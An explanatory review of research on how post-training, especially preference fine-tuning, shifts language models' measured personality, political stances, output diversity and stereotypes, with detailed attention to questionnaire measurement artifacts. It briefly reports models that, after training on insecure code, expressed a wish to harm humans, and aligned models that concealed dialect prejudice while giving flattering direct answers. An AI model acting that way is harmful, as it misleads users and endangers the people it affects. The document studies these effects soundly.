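# How preference fine-tuning changes a language model's measured personality, values and social biases

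## Base models, aligned models and three accounts of the difference

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it has usually had some training in answering questions. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjusts the model until it tends to write answers like the better ones.

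Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists and pollsters give to people. A finished assistant often scores differently from its base model, the text predictor that its developer started with, and people disagree about why. Further training might give every model roughly the same assistant character, reduce the range of characters that a model can express, or change only the style of the answers.

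Most of the studies compare a base model with the finished assistant. Preference fine-tuning is only one of several kinds of training that happen in between, so these studies measure the combined effect of all of them. To isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between training stages, but few developers publish them.

### From text predictor to assistant

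In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers web pages, books, code and forum threads and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", moves on to John McCain, and then produces fragments about an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The output includes the right answer, but the rest reads like a scraped almanac page, which is a reasonable guess at where such a sentence might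 occur.

Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, answers the same prompt with "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. A finished assistant like this is called an aligned model, whether or not its values are good. Post-training, the process that turns a base model into an aligned one, usually has three parts.

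Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on prompts paired with example answers, so it learns to imitate those answers. People or another model write the examples.

Preference optimization, or preference fine-tuning, comes next. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The language model then generates answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of compared answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected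 one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

In practice, unlike SFT, preference optimization uses judgments of whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid. Lambert thinks it mainly changes a model's style. If someone is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a model might reply "You'll be fine" and tell them to stop overthinking it, or it might acknowledge the stress and then suggest one quick practice run. Both answers contain much the same advice, but training on people's comparisons can move a model from the blunt one to the warm one.

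The newest part of post-training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing the result of a sum or running the model's code, and rewards the model if it is right, so nobody's preferences enter directly. This stage is growing. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the method famous, used 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time on it, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert expects post-training to keep using more computing time. In the newest models, a gap between base and aligned scores may therefore owe a good deal to this stage rather than to preference fine-tuning.

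Some developers also shape personality on purpose. Anthropic introduced what it calls character training with Claude 3, aiming for traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert describes this as ordinary post-training with narrower goals and says public research has largely not explored it. If a Claude model scores high on openness, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic intended it.

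### What changed, and which stage changed it

These are separate questions, and comparing base and aligned models can only answer the one about what changed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show how much such a comparison can miss. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models for which the Allen Institute publishes the checkpoints, and sampled 16 answers per prompt to measure how much they differed in meaning. They compared two versions: Think, which learns to reason at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. By the end of training, Think had kept 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct 34%, but the losses came at different stages. Think lost 62 percentage points during SFT and 4 during DPO, then regained 4 in reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38 during SFT, 23 during DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning.

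So DPO did a lot in one version and very little in the other, although the recipe was the same. Karouzos and colleagues put this down to the data: Think's SFT examples came from only two teacher models, and after that there was little variety left to lose. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since Instruct's SFT started from the Think model and partly undid its losses.)

For opinions, comparisons of checkpoints suggest that the preference stage matters even less. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, criticize earlier work for mostly evaluating models after the final stage. They followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through SFT and then preference optimization, recording their stances on topics like immigration and abortion. SFT mostly set the stances, and preference optimization on a standard dataset changed them little, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers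 in such datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers expressed different values, preference optimization could change the models' stances. A chatbot's political stances may therefore come from its SFT data rather than from RLHF.

A comparison can also start from the wrong base model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had to use a different checkpoint in place of the released base version of OLMo 2 for part of its analysis, because the developer had not started post-training from the released version. The problem is worse with commercial models. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's davinci-002 with gpt-3.5-turbo as a before-and-after pair, but advised caution about the result because the researchers could not confirm that davinci-002 was the base of gpt-3.5-turbo.

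*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that no one can rule out that newer base models, including Llama and Mistral, were trained on text from other language models. If a base model was trained on many chatbot answers, it presumably already behaves somewhat like a chatbot, and the measured difference between it and the aligned model will be too small.

### What the tests ask

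Personality tests mostly use the Big Five traits, which psychologists use to describe how people differ: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe it.

Moral foundations questionnaires measure how much weight a person gives to different considerations in moral judgements, mainly care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Political opinion tests use questions and answer options from real polls and compare the model's answers with the public's.

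Tests of cognitive bias measure systematic errors in judgement. An example is the framing effect, where people choose differently depending on whether they hear that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die.

Stereotype tests can ask a model about a group directly, or measure its bias indirectly, without asking for an opinion. In an indirect test, Yahia and colleagues compare the probability that a model gives to "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the probability it gives to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They then count how often the stereotyped version is more probable across many such pairs. A score of 50% would mean no overall lean.

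### Three accounts

According to the persona account, pretraining teaches a model to write as a vast number of characters, because continuing a novel, a speech or a forum quarrel requires predicting how the people in it would go on. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and fills in the details. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give this view its current name in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. They point out that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like the transcript of a conversation with one.

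The account predicts that training an assistant on a response makes it more like the sort of character who would give that response, including in other situations. This fits the finding, which surprised many people, that models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans, though nothing in the training mentioned it. On a personality test, traits should then change together in a way that makes sense for one character. Prompting should still be able to bring out the other characters. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and completed the file, much as a base model would.

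The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the idea covers. In one of their experiments, a user describes two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. When asked to continue the user's sentence, the model made the coin land on the task it liked 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time. The base model's split was typically close to even. The assistant's preferences had therefore influenced text that was supposed to be the user's.

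In the narrowing account, alignment reduces the variety of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment methods can make a model worse at reflecting the spread of answers in a population. If 70% of writers on the internet answer a question with yes and 30% with no, a model trained to predict them does best by giving yes a probability of 70%. Nothing in preference training ties the model's answers to those proportions. To test the hypothesis, they measured the distance between a model's spread of answers and a human one, where zero is a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on international opinion questions, compared with the US public, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after. For Gemma 7B on a 120-question personality inventory, it rose from 0.29 to 0.56. The distance rose in every comparison except the one between the doubtful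 OpenAI pair on the personality inventory.

One reasonable defence of post-training is that some of the variety it removed was just mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the lost variety was still missing on prompts with formatting rules, so the narrowing there was mostly real. On short programming problems, only 38% was still missing. This defence doesn't apply to personality items, which have no wrong answers. A different one might, because a real person also gives much the same answers from day to day and doesn't vary as a population does. Whether a narrower spread counts as damage depends on whether the model was supposed to represent a population or an individual.

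The surface account holds that post-training changes how a model phrases things but not what it learned in pretraining. Its general form is the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes the hypothesis from its 2023 source: a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for today's heavily post-trained models, which learn long chains of reasoning that go well beyond formatting.

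The version for social bias is narrower, and that objection does not rule it out. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, showed language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English and had them describe the speaker, without mentioning race. GPT-4's top words for speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it openly about African Americans, its answers included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant". They concluded that human feedback had taught the models to hide the prejudice. The gap between the two sets of descriptions was particularly wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, but these also differ from the older models in the study in size and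 many other ways.

If that is right, more training should improve the answers to direct questions and leave the answers to indirect ones unchanged. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports this pattern in two small Llama 3.2 models. By contrast, *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that alignment reduced open bias in Llama 3 70B but increased bias on an indirect test, where the model linked negative words with "black" 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after.

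Roughly, then, this is what each account leads one to expect:

| Account | Ordinary questions, no role given | Asked to play someone else | Indirect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Traits shift together, towards a helpful professional | Other characters still appear | Depends on the character |
| Narrowing | Answers pile up on a few options | Characters grow more alike, if the loss is deep | Nothing definite |
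| Surface | Politer, more acceptable answers | Old opinions can come back | Little change |

Most testing covers the predictions in the left-hand column, where the three accounts barely conflict; their disagreement is in the other two columns. For example, a base model might continue a question about immigration with support, hostility or indifference, in about the proportions found on the web. After post-training, it might reply almost every time that reasonable people disagree. This can be described both as a cautious professional character and as three opinions reduced to one. If the same model is then asked to write an argument set in a pub, the hostility and the support might both return, as the surface account predicts. All three descriptions would be true of this model, and plain questionnaires could not distinguish between the accounts, however many were used.

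Real models can be mixed in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the surface account holds for how a network represents a text but not for the whole model, because after post-training some models had less of the represented information available when answering.

Karouzos and colleagues found a result that goes against a simple reading of "only the style changes". On story-writing prompts, the Think model told more similar stories than the base model, but in much more varied words. Variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their measure, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

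### Three meanings of "less variance"

Papers often report that alignment reduces variance or diversity, but they don't all mean the same thing by those terms. Repeat variance is how much one model's answers to the same item differ across repeated runs and prompt wordings. Persona range is how much the characters one model can express differ from one another when it is asked to take on roles. Between-model spread is how much models from different families or developers differ on the same test.

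A hypothetical example shows how the three accounts differ. Two developers each train a model, and a researcher has both models rate the statement "I enjoy large parties" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Model A, base | Model A, aligned | Model B, base | Model B, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, no role given | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
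| Answering as a hermit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answering as a party host | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Repeat variance has dropped to zero. Persona range is unchanged, because each model still goes from 1 to 5 when the role changes. Between-model spread is also unchanged, because A still averages 2 and B still averages 4. If training had instead moved both averages to 3 and left repeat variance alone, only between-model spread would have fallen. The headline "alignment makes models less diverse" could describe either result equally well.

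A fall in repeat variance fits the persona account, since a settled character gives consistent answers, but a large fall in persona range would count against it. Sorensen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a model that matches a population's spread of answers and one that people can steer to a chosen perspective. They measured the spread of answers and say that steering needs further evaluation. The figures from Karouzos and colleagues also concern repeat variance.

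Other studies examine how much answers vary between models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, and report a good deal of both. When asked questions with no single right answer, different companies' models often gave the same ideas and sometimes the same phrases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a baseline that makes any two answers to the same question look alike. Some similarity remained after a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

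## Giving the same test to a base model and an aligned model

A person taking a personality questionnaire reads a statement and ticks a box. A language model only continues text, so the researcher has to write a prompt after which one of the boxes is the likely next thing. For the statement "I enjoy large parties", a typical prompt for a base model is:

```
How well does this statement describe you: "I enjoy large parties"?
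A. Disagree strongly
B. Disagree a little
C. Neither agree nor disagree
D. Agree a little
E. Agree strongly
Answer:
```

The most probable next token should now be one of the five letters, but a base model may produce something else, such as a blank line or a second question.

An aligned model usually gets the same text inside a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. Researchers often add an instruction too. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) told OpenAI's chat models to respond with a single letter, because without that instruction, most questions had no option letter among the five most probable tokens.

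The two models received different prompts, so a gap between their scores could come from the template or the instruction instead of the training. Researchers can check for this by running both models in both formats, as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart did in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). If the gap appears in only one format, the format is at least part of the cause.

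### Written answers and option probabilities

One way to score an item is to sample the model's answer many times and count how often it picks each option. The other is to read the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to E right after "Answer:" and rescale them to sum to one. If A to E count as 1 to 5, the item's score is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities. Using the probabilities removes sampling noise, but some companies don't release them, so for those models *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten sampled answers instead.

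Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters and letting the model write its answer can give different results even when both methods work correctly. A letter with a space before it and the same letter without one are different tokens, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds their probabilities together. If option A has two such tokens at 0.25 each and option B has a single token at 0.40, A has the higher total, but a model that writes its most probable token would answer B.

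Dividing each option's probability by the total for all options also hides how small that total was. Suppose a base model gives D a probability of 0.3% and B 0.1%, and the rest goes to tokens that aren't options. After division, D has 75% and B has 25%, which looks like a clear preference. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped pairs in which either model gave valid answers less than 80% of the probability on average. In base models, that share fell from about 90% to below 10% without the structured ending of the prompt.

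The usual problem with aligned models is that they refuse to answer. If a reply begins "As an AI, I don't attend parties", its first token is "As", and the option letters share whatever probability is left. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more accurate than first-token probabilities and depended less on the option letters. Scoring by probabilities may therefore make an aligned model look less consistent than it is, while a base model's written answers may be hard to score. It seems safest to use both methods and check whether they agree.

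Researchers also have to decide how to score missing answers, and some scoring rules would make a model that refused every question look perfectly moderate. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, scored a non-response from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as 3, the middle of the scale. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gave every option the same probability when no valid letter appeared among the 20 most probable tokens.

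### Choosing a letter or a position

Models can also favour an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Order bias is a preference for a position in the list, such as first or last, and label bias is a preference for a letter or number.

In the best-known test, from 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 43 models, the newest of which were Llama 3 and GPT-4. They gave each model 25 questions on matters like sex, health insurance and income from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They then repeated the questions with the options in different orders. If a model responds only to content, each letter should come up equally often across all the orders. Every model showed a substantial bias on the letter A, which was strongest in small models and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. When the researchers relabelled option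 B as "I", small models favoured "I", probably because so many English sentences start with it.

Averaging over all the orders cancels these biases. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the size of the model. They split evenly on sex, which roughly matches the census, but also on whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people in the census answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, the closest to the human data, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

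Aligned models do better in newer tests. *RBCorr* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models spread their answers across the labels more evenly than their base versions did, and that larger models did so more evenly than smaller ones. That test used questions with correct answers, so greater skill could explain the result. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 43 models political questions and found that shuffling the options mostly did not change the answers, except in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

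The order of answer options can change a model's answers to individual items while barely changing the average. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), keeping one fixed order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of items flipped between "unknown" and a real answer when the options moved. According to *GYROval* (2026), shuffling the options removes the order bias, but telling the model that they are in random order or asking it to reason first does not. On a rating scale, where a full shuffle would be confusing, the researcher can reverse the direction. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved a small Phi-3 model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale, equivalent to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

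### A model that answers at random

Suppose a base model picks each number from 1 to 5 equally often, whatever the statement. Its average answer is 3. The squared distances from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 2. Although this model has no traits, it looks moderate on every trait and rather changeable on a personality report.

Now suppose further training teaches the model to answer definitely, and it picks 4 every time. If all the statements describe extraverts, its measured extraversion rises from 3 to 4 and the variance of its answers falls from 2 to 0. A researcher could easily mistake this change in answering style for the model becoming more outgoing and more stable. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found shifted averages and lower variability in aligned models, so other possible causes of that combination matter.

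Reversed items, which an extravert would reject, help to tell. An example is "I prefer a quiet evening alone". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give simple formulas for separating a trait from a habit of answering high or low. If F is the average raw answer to the ordinary items and R the average raw answer to the reversed ones, then on a scale from 1 to 5:

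- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2
- response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

| Model | F | R | Variance on one item | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Always picks 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| Answers like a mild extravert | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers like someone in the middle | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The formulas identify a model that always picks 4. Reversing the order of the options then shows whether the model is choosing by position or agreeing with everything. Its answers change to 2 if it always picks the fourth option, and stay at 4 if it agrees with every statement.

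But the formulas give the same trait score to a model that answers at random and one that consistently answers as a moderate, and only the variance distinguishes them. Even if the aligned model answers like a mild extravert, it would be wrong to say that training moved it from moderate to extraverted, because the base model had no position to move from.

To claim that a trait changed, a researcher needs evidence that the base model was responding to the statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to get it. The researchers gave the Political Compass, a test with 62 political statements, to eight aligned Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and counted how many answers leaned in the same political direction. A model that ignores the statements scores 50%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50% throughout, so its position near the centre of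 the compass was not evidence of centrism. Gemma 3 27B leaned left on 71% of the economic items. Shuffling the answer options also matters on this test, because a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would land 4.36 points towards authoritarian on a scale from −10 to 10.

High variance in a base model's answers can be noise, or it can reflect what the model has learned about how people differ. If it reflects learned differences, the spread should change with the question, as it does in the census figures. An even split on every question suggests that the model is answering at random.

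This matters for the narrowing account because a model that guesses can appear to represent a population. If 60% of people say yes to a question, a model that answers yes or no at random is off by 10 percentage points, and one that always says yes is off by 40. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly split. This effect could explain some of the increase in distance from human answers that Sorensen and colleagues measured after alignment.

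### Agreeing with opposite statements

Real models show the kind of response bias in the table. Sühr and colleagues gave three aligned models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of about a million people. They measured agree bias, the average score on ordinary items minus the average flipped score on reversed items, which is twice the response bias in the formula above. Agree bias was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They suspected that RLHF caused the models' bias, since human judges may prefer a model that agrees with them.

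The much larger test by Meyer and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. They gave 56 aligned models a 300-item personality inventory and a set of risk-taking tests. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that agreed more with the first kind of statement also agreed more with the second. Five models gave the same number to every item. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. But some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, which doesn't look like a general eagerness to please.

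Those percentages don't seem to arise just because all assistants have the same personality, which would leave only response bias to differ between them. A shared friendly, calm character should score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but the models' trait scores were near the middle of the scale. Company-run models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, showed less response bias than open ones but more than the average person. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so their study cannot show whether post-training creates the bias or reduces it.

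Models can lean the other way on yes-or-no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rephrasing questions as yes-or-no questions significantly changed the answers in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes the English result as a lean towards "no".

Repeating a test question doesn't reveal whether a model contradicts itself on opposite statements. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout gave the same answer to a duplicate item about 93% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But it also agreed with both or disagreed with both of two opposite statements 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

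### Whether the five traits appear in models

Psychologists trust Big Five tests partly because of how the answers group together. People who call themselves talkative also tend to say that they are outgoing and not quiet, while their answers about worrying vary mostly independently. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such groups.

Sühr and colleagues looked for these groups in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. Each model answered a 60-item test as 100 different characters, such as a vegan who does yoga and works in marketing. Human answers fall into five clean groups, with reversed items pointing the opposite way, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable, the five-trait structure scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the models. It scored only 0.71 for people on a similar test, so 0.95 is hard to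 reach.

The models nevertheless scored well on Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of a test's reliability. Llama 2 reached 0.94, compared with 0.87 for humans. Alpha rises whenever answers to different items correlate, whatever the reason. Among the 29 tests that Meyer and colleagues used, the models' apparent consistency almost disappeared on those with as many reversed items as ordinary ones.

This result concerns the roles a model plays more than its usual assistant persona, because most answers didn't vary enough to analyse when models weren't assigned characters. Other work is more favourable to personality tests. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested 18 models, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the personality test proved reliable and valid for eight of them.

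Language models' traits may be structured differently from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire written for language models and found five stable factors that did not match the Big Five. However, the models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same qualities. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that scores on items for the same trait were correlated on standard questionnaires, but no more than chance when the researchers scored the models from the probabilities of generated text. The correlation on standard questionnaires may arise because the models recognize them.

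If an aligned model scores higher on agreeableness than its base model, its answers to the agreeableness items have changed. The score alone gives little reason to expect the model to behave in the other ways agreeable people tend to.

### What a comparison must report

- The exact prompt and format for each model, with results for both models in both formats.
- The scoring method, the number of refusals and unusable answers, and how the researchers counted them.
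- The total probability on valid options for each model, and the minimum they required.
- Results with the options shuffled or the scale reversed.
- Separate averages for ordinary and reversed items.
- The average and variance that random answering would produce, and evidence that the base model does better than that.
- Variation across prompt wordings as well as repeated runs. Debevc and colleagues found that making a model always choose its most probable answer removes the variation between runs but makes the answers more sensitive to wording.

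## Questionnaires on personality and moral foundations

People taking the Big Five Inventory rate how well short descriptions fit them, such as "is talkative" or "tends to be quiet", on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for a trait is the average rating across its items, after subtracting the rating for each reversed item from 6. "Tends to be quiet" is a reversed item for extraversion, so someone who rates it 2 and rates "is talkative" 4 scores 4 on both, which counts as fairly extraverted.

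The Moral Foundations Questionnaire works similarly. A typical care item in its second version is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", and a person's care score is their average rating on such items. The second version splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they have earned), but researchers who want the original five foundations can average the two scores. A higher score isn't necessarily better. Conservatives, for example, tend to put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do.

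### More open, more agreeable and calmer

The most direct evidence on personality comes from Han and colleagues, who gave six small base models and the aligned version of each the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (instructions that come before the question) and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). One system prompt was empty, and the other two were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions".

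On average, the aligned models' self-reports scored higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism, than the base models' did. Their answers also varied less on every scale except agreeableness, where the difference in variation was not significant.

The size of the drop in variability is unclear. Han and colleagues report 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in their introduction, but 60% to 66% in a figure caption. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle score, and the introduction may use another measure. Even so, a drop of at least 60% on every trait is hard to reconcile with the result for agreeableness. The researchers may also have pooled the scores of all six models, in which case part of the drop would reflect smaller differences between models rather than less variation across repeated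 runs of the same model.

The sizes of the trait differences also need correcting. Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that used the six scores to predict whether answers came from a base model or an aligned one. They took the openness coefficient of 1.48 to mean that aligned models score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, but a logistic coefficient is a change in log-odds. If openness rises by one standard deviation and the other five scores stay the same, the odds that the answers came from an aligned model are multiplied by e^1.48, or about 4.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 81%.

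| Trait | Coefficient | Odds multiply by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 4.4 | below 0.001 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 2.1 | 0.041 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.89 | 0.739 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.54 | 0.089 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

Converting such a coefficient into a difference between averages requires extra assumptions. If openness were the only predictor, and both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, 1.48 would correspond to a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. But the regression had six predictors, and the aligned scores were less spread out than the base scores, so 1.1 is a rough guess, and the directions of the coefficients are more trustworthy than their sizes.

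Some of the gap may come from how the models were tested. The prompt for the base models ended in "My rating is", while the aligned models had a different prompt. Any random answering by the base models would also pull all their scores towards 3, which could widen the gap.

### Answers that look good

Aligned models may simply give answers that make them look good, as people do when they apply for jobs. Han and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), among others, who found that language models often score unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which Han and colleagues describe as a bias towards positive stereotypes. An open, agreeable and calm personality is close to what most job applicants would like to show.

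The links between traits support this explanation. In the aligned models, higher self-regulation went with more openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with less neuroticism. Han and colleagues interpret this as a more coherent, human-like personality, since studies of people find most of the same links. But extraversion had the largest coefficient of the five (23.3, against 12.3 for conscientiousness), and in people its relation to self-control is mixed. A single habit of giving flattering answers, stronger in some models or runs than in others, would produce the whole pattern. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness had a reliable link with self-regulation.

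Conscientiousness fits the comparison with job applicants less well. An applicant would claim to be hard-working, but the aligned models did not score significantly higher on conscientiousness, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. This may be because the regression controls for self-regulation. The two scales overlap a good deal, so holding self-regulation fixed could hide a rise in conscientiousness.

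Socially desirable answering therefore explains most of the profile, but it is hard to distinguish from the persona account, in which the model has taken on the character of a helpful professional. Such a character would also describe itself as kind and calm, perhaps accurately. The two explanations differ on behaviour, because a model that has only learned to present itself well need not behave any differently.

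Assistants could all lean towards flattering answers and still differ in personality. Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test called TRAIT, which asks about specific scenarios instead of general self-descriptions. Han and colleagues list their study among the larger ones in which model families had consistent but distinct personalities.

### Do the traits predict behaviour?

In people, personality scores predict behaviour to some extent. Han and colleagues checked whether the same is true of twelve aligned models: the six small ones and six larger ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They measured five kinds of behaviour:

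- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
- **Stereotyping.** The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White.
- **Overconfidence.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, which the researchers compare with its accuracy.
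- **Inconsistency.** The model sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating, which should match the first.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a comment from a user who takes the opposite side.

Research on people predicts the direction of most links between traits and task behavior. Conscientious people take fewer risks, for example, and extraverts take more. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%.

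Larger models came closer to the human pattern. The small Llama and Qwen models matched the expected direction 43% to 50% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%. Only Qwen3 235B was reliably better than chance. Today's assistants are far more capable than any of these models, so the overall result may not hold for them.

The model-by-model figures also have a statistical problem. They depend on correlations across repeated runs of the same model, and aligned models describe themselves in almost the same way every time. If a careful person took a personality test 27 times, we wouldn't expect the tiny differences between the results to predict how many cards they turned over each time, and the lack of a correlation wouldn't show whether the person was careful.

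The persona prompts avoid this problem because they change the trait on purpose. One read "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". Across three styles of prompt, the agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 in a regression that predicted whether the model had been given a persona. The coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, and most were not significant. A disciplined persona raised self-reported self-regulation (2.2 to 2.9) but had no significant effect on risk-taking (−0.14 to 0.20).

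This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model's self-description can change without a matching change in its behaviour. But the tasks may have left little room for the personas to affect behaviour. The card task is a probability problem because the model is told to get as many points as possible. A disciplined character has no obvious reason to solve it differently from anyone else. And a compassionate person need not change their mind about a moral dilemma whenever someone disagrees.

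Han and colleagues' results show that an aligned model's self-description is a poor guide to its behavior. They did not give these tasks to base models, so the results don't show whether post-training changed that behavior.

### Training a personality instead of requesting one

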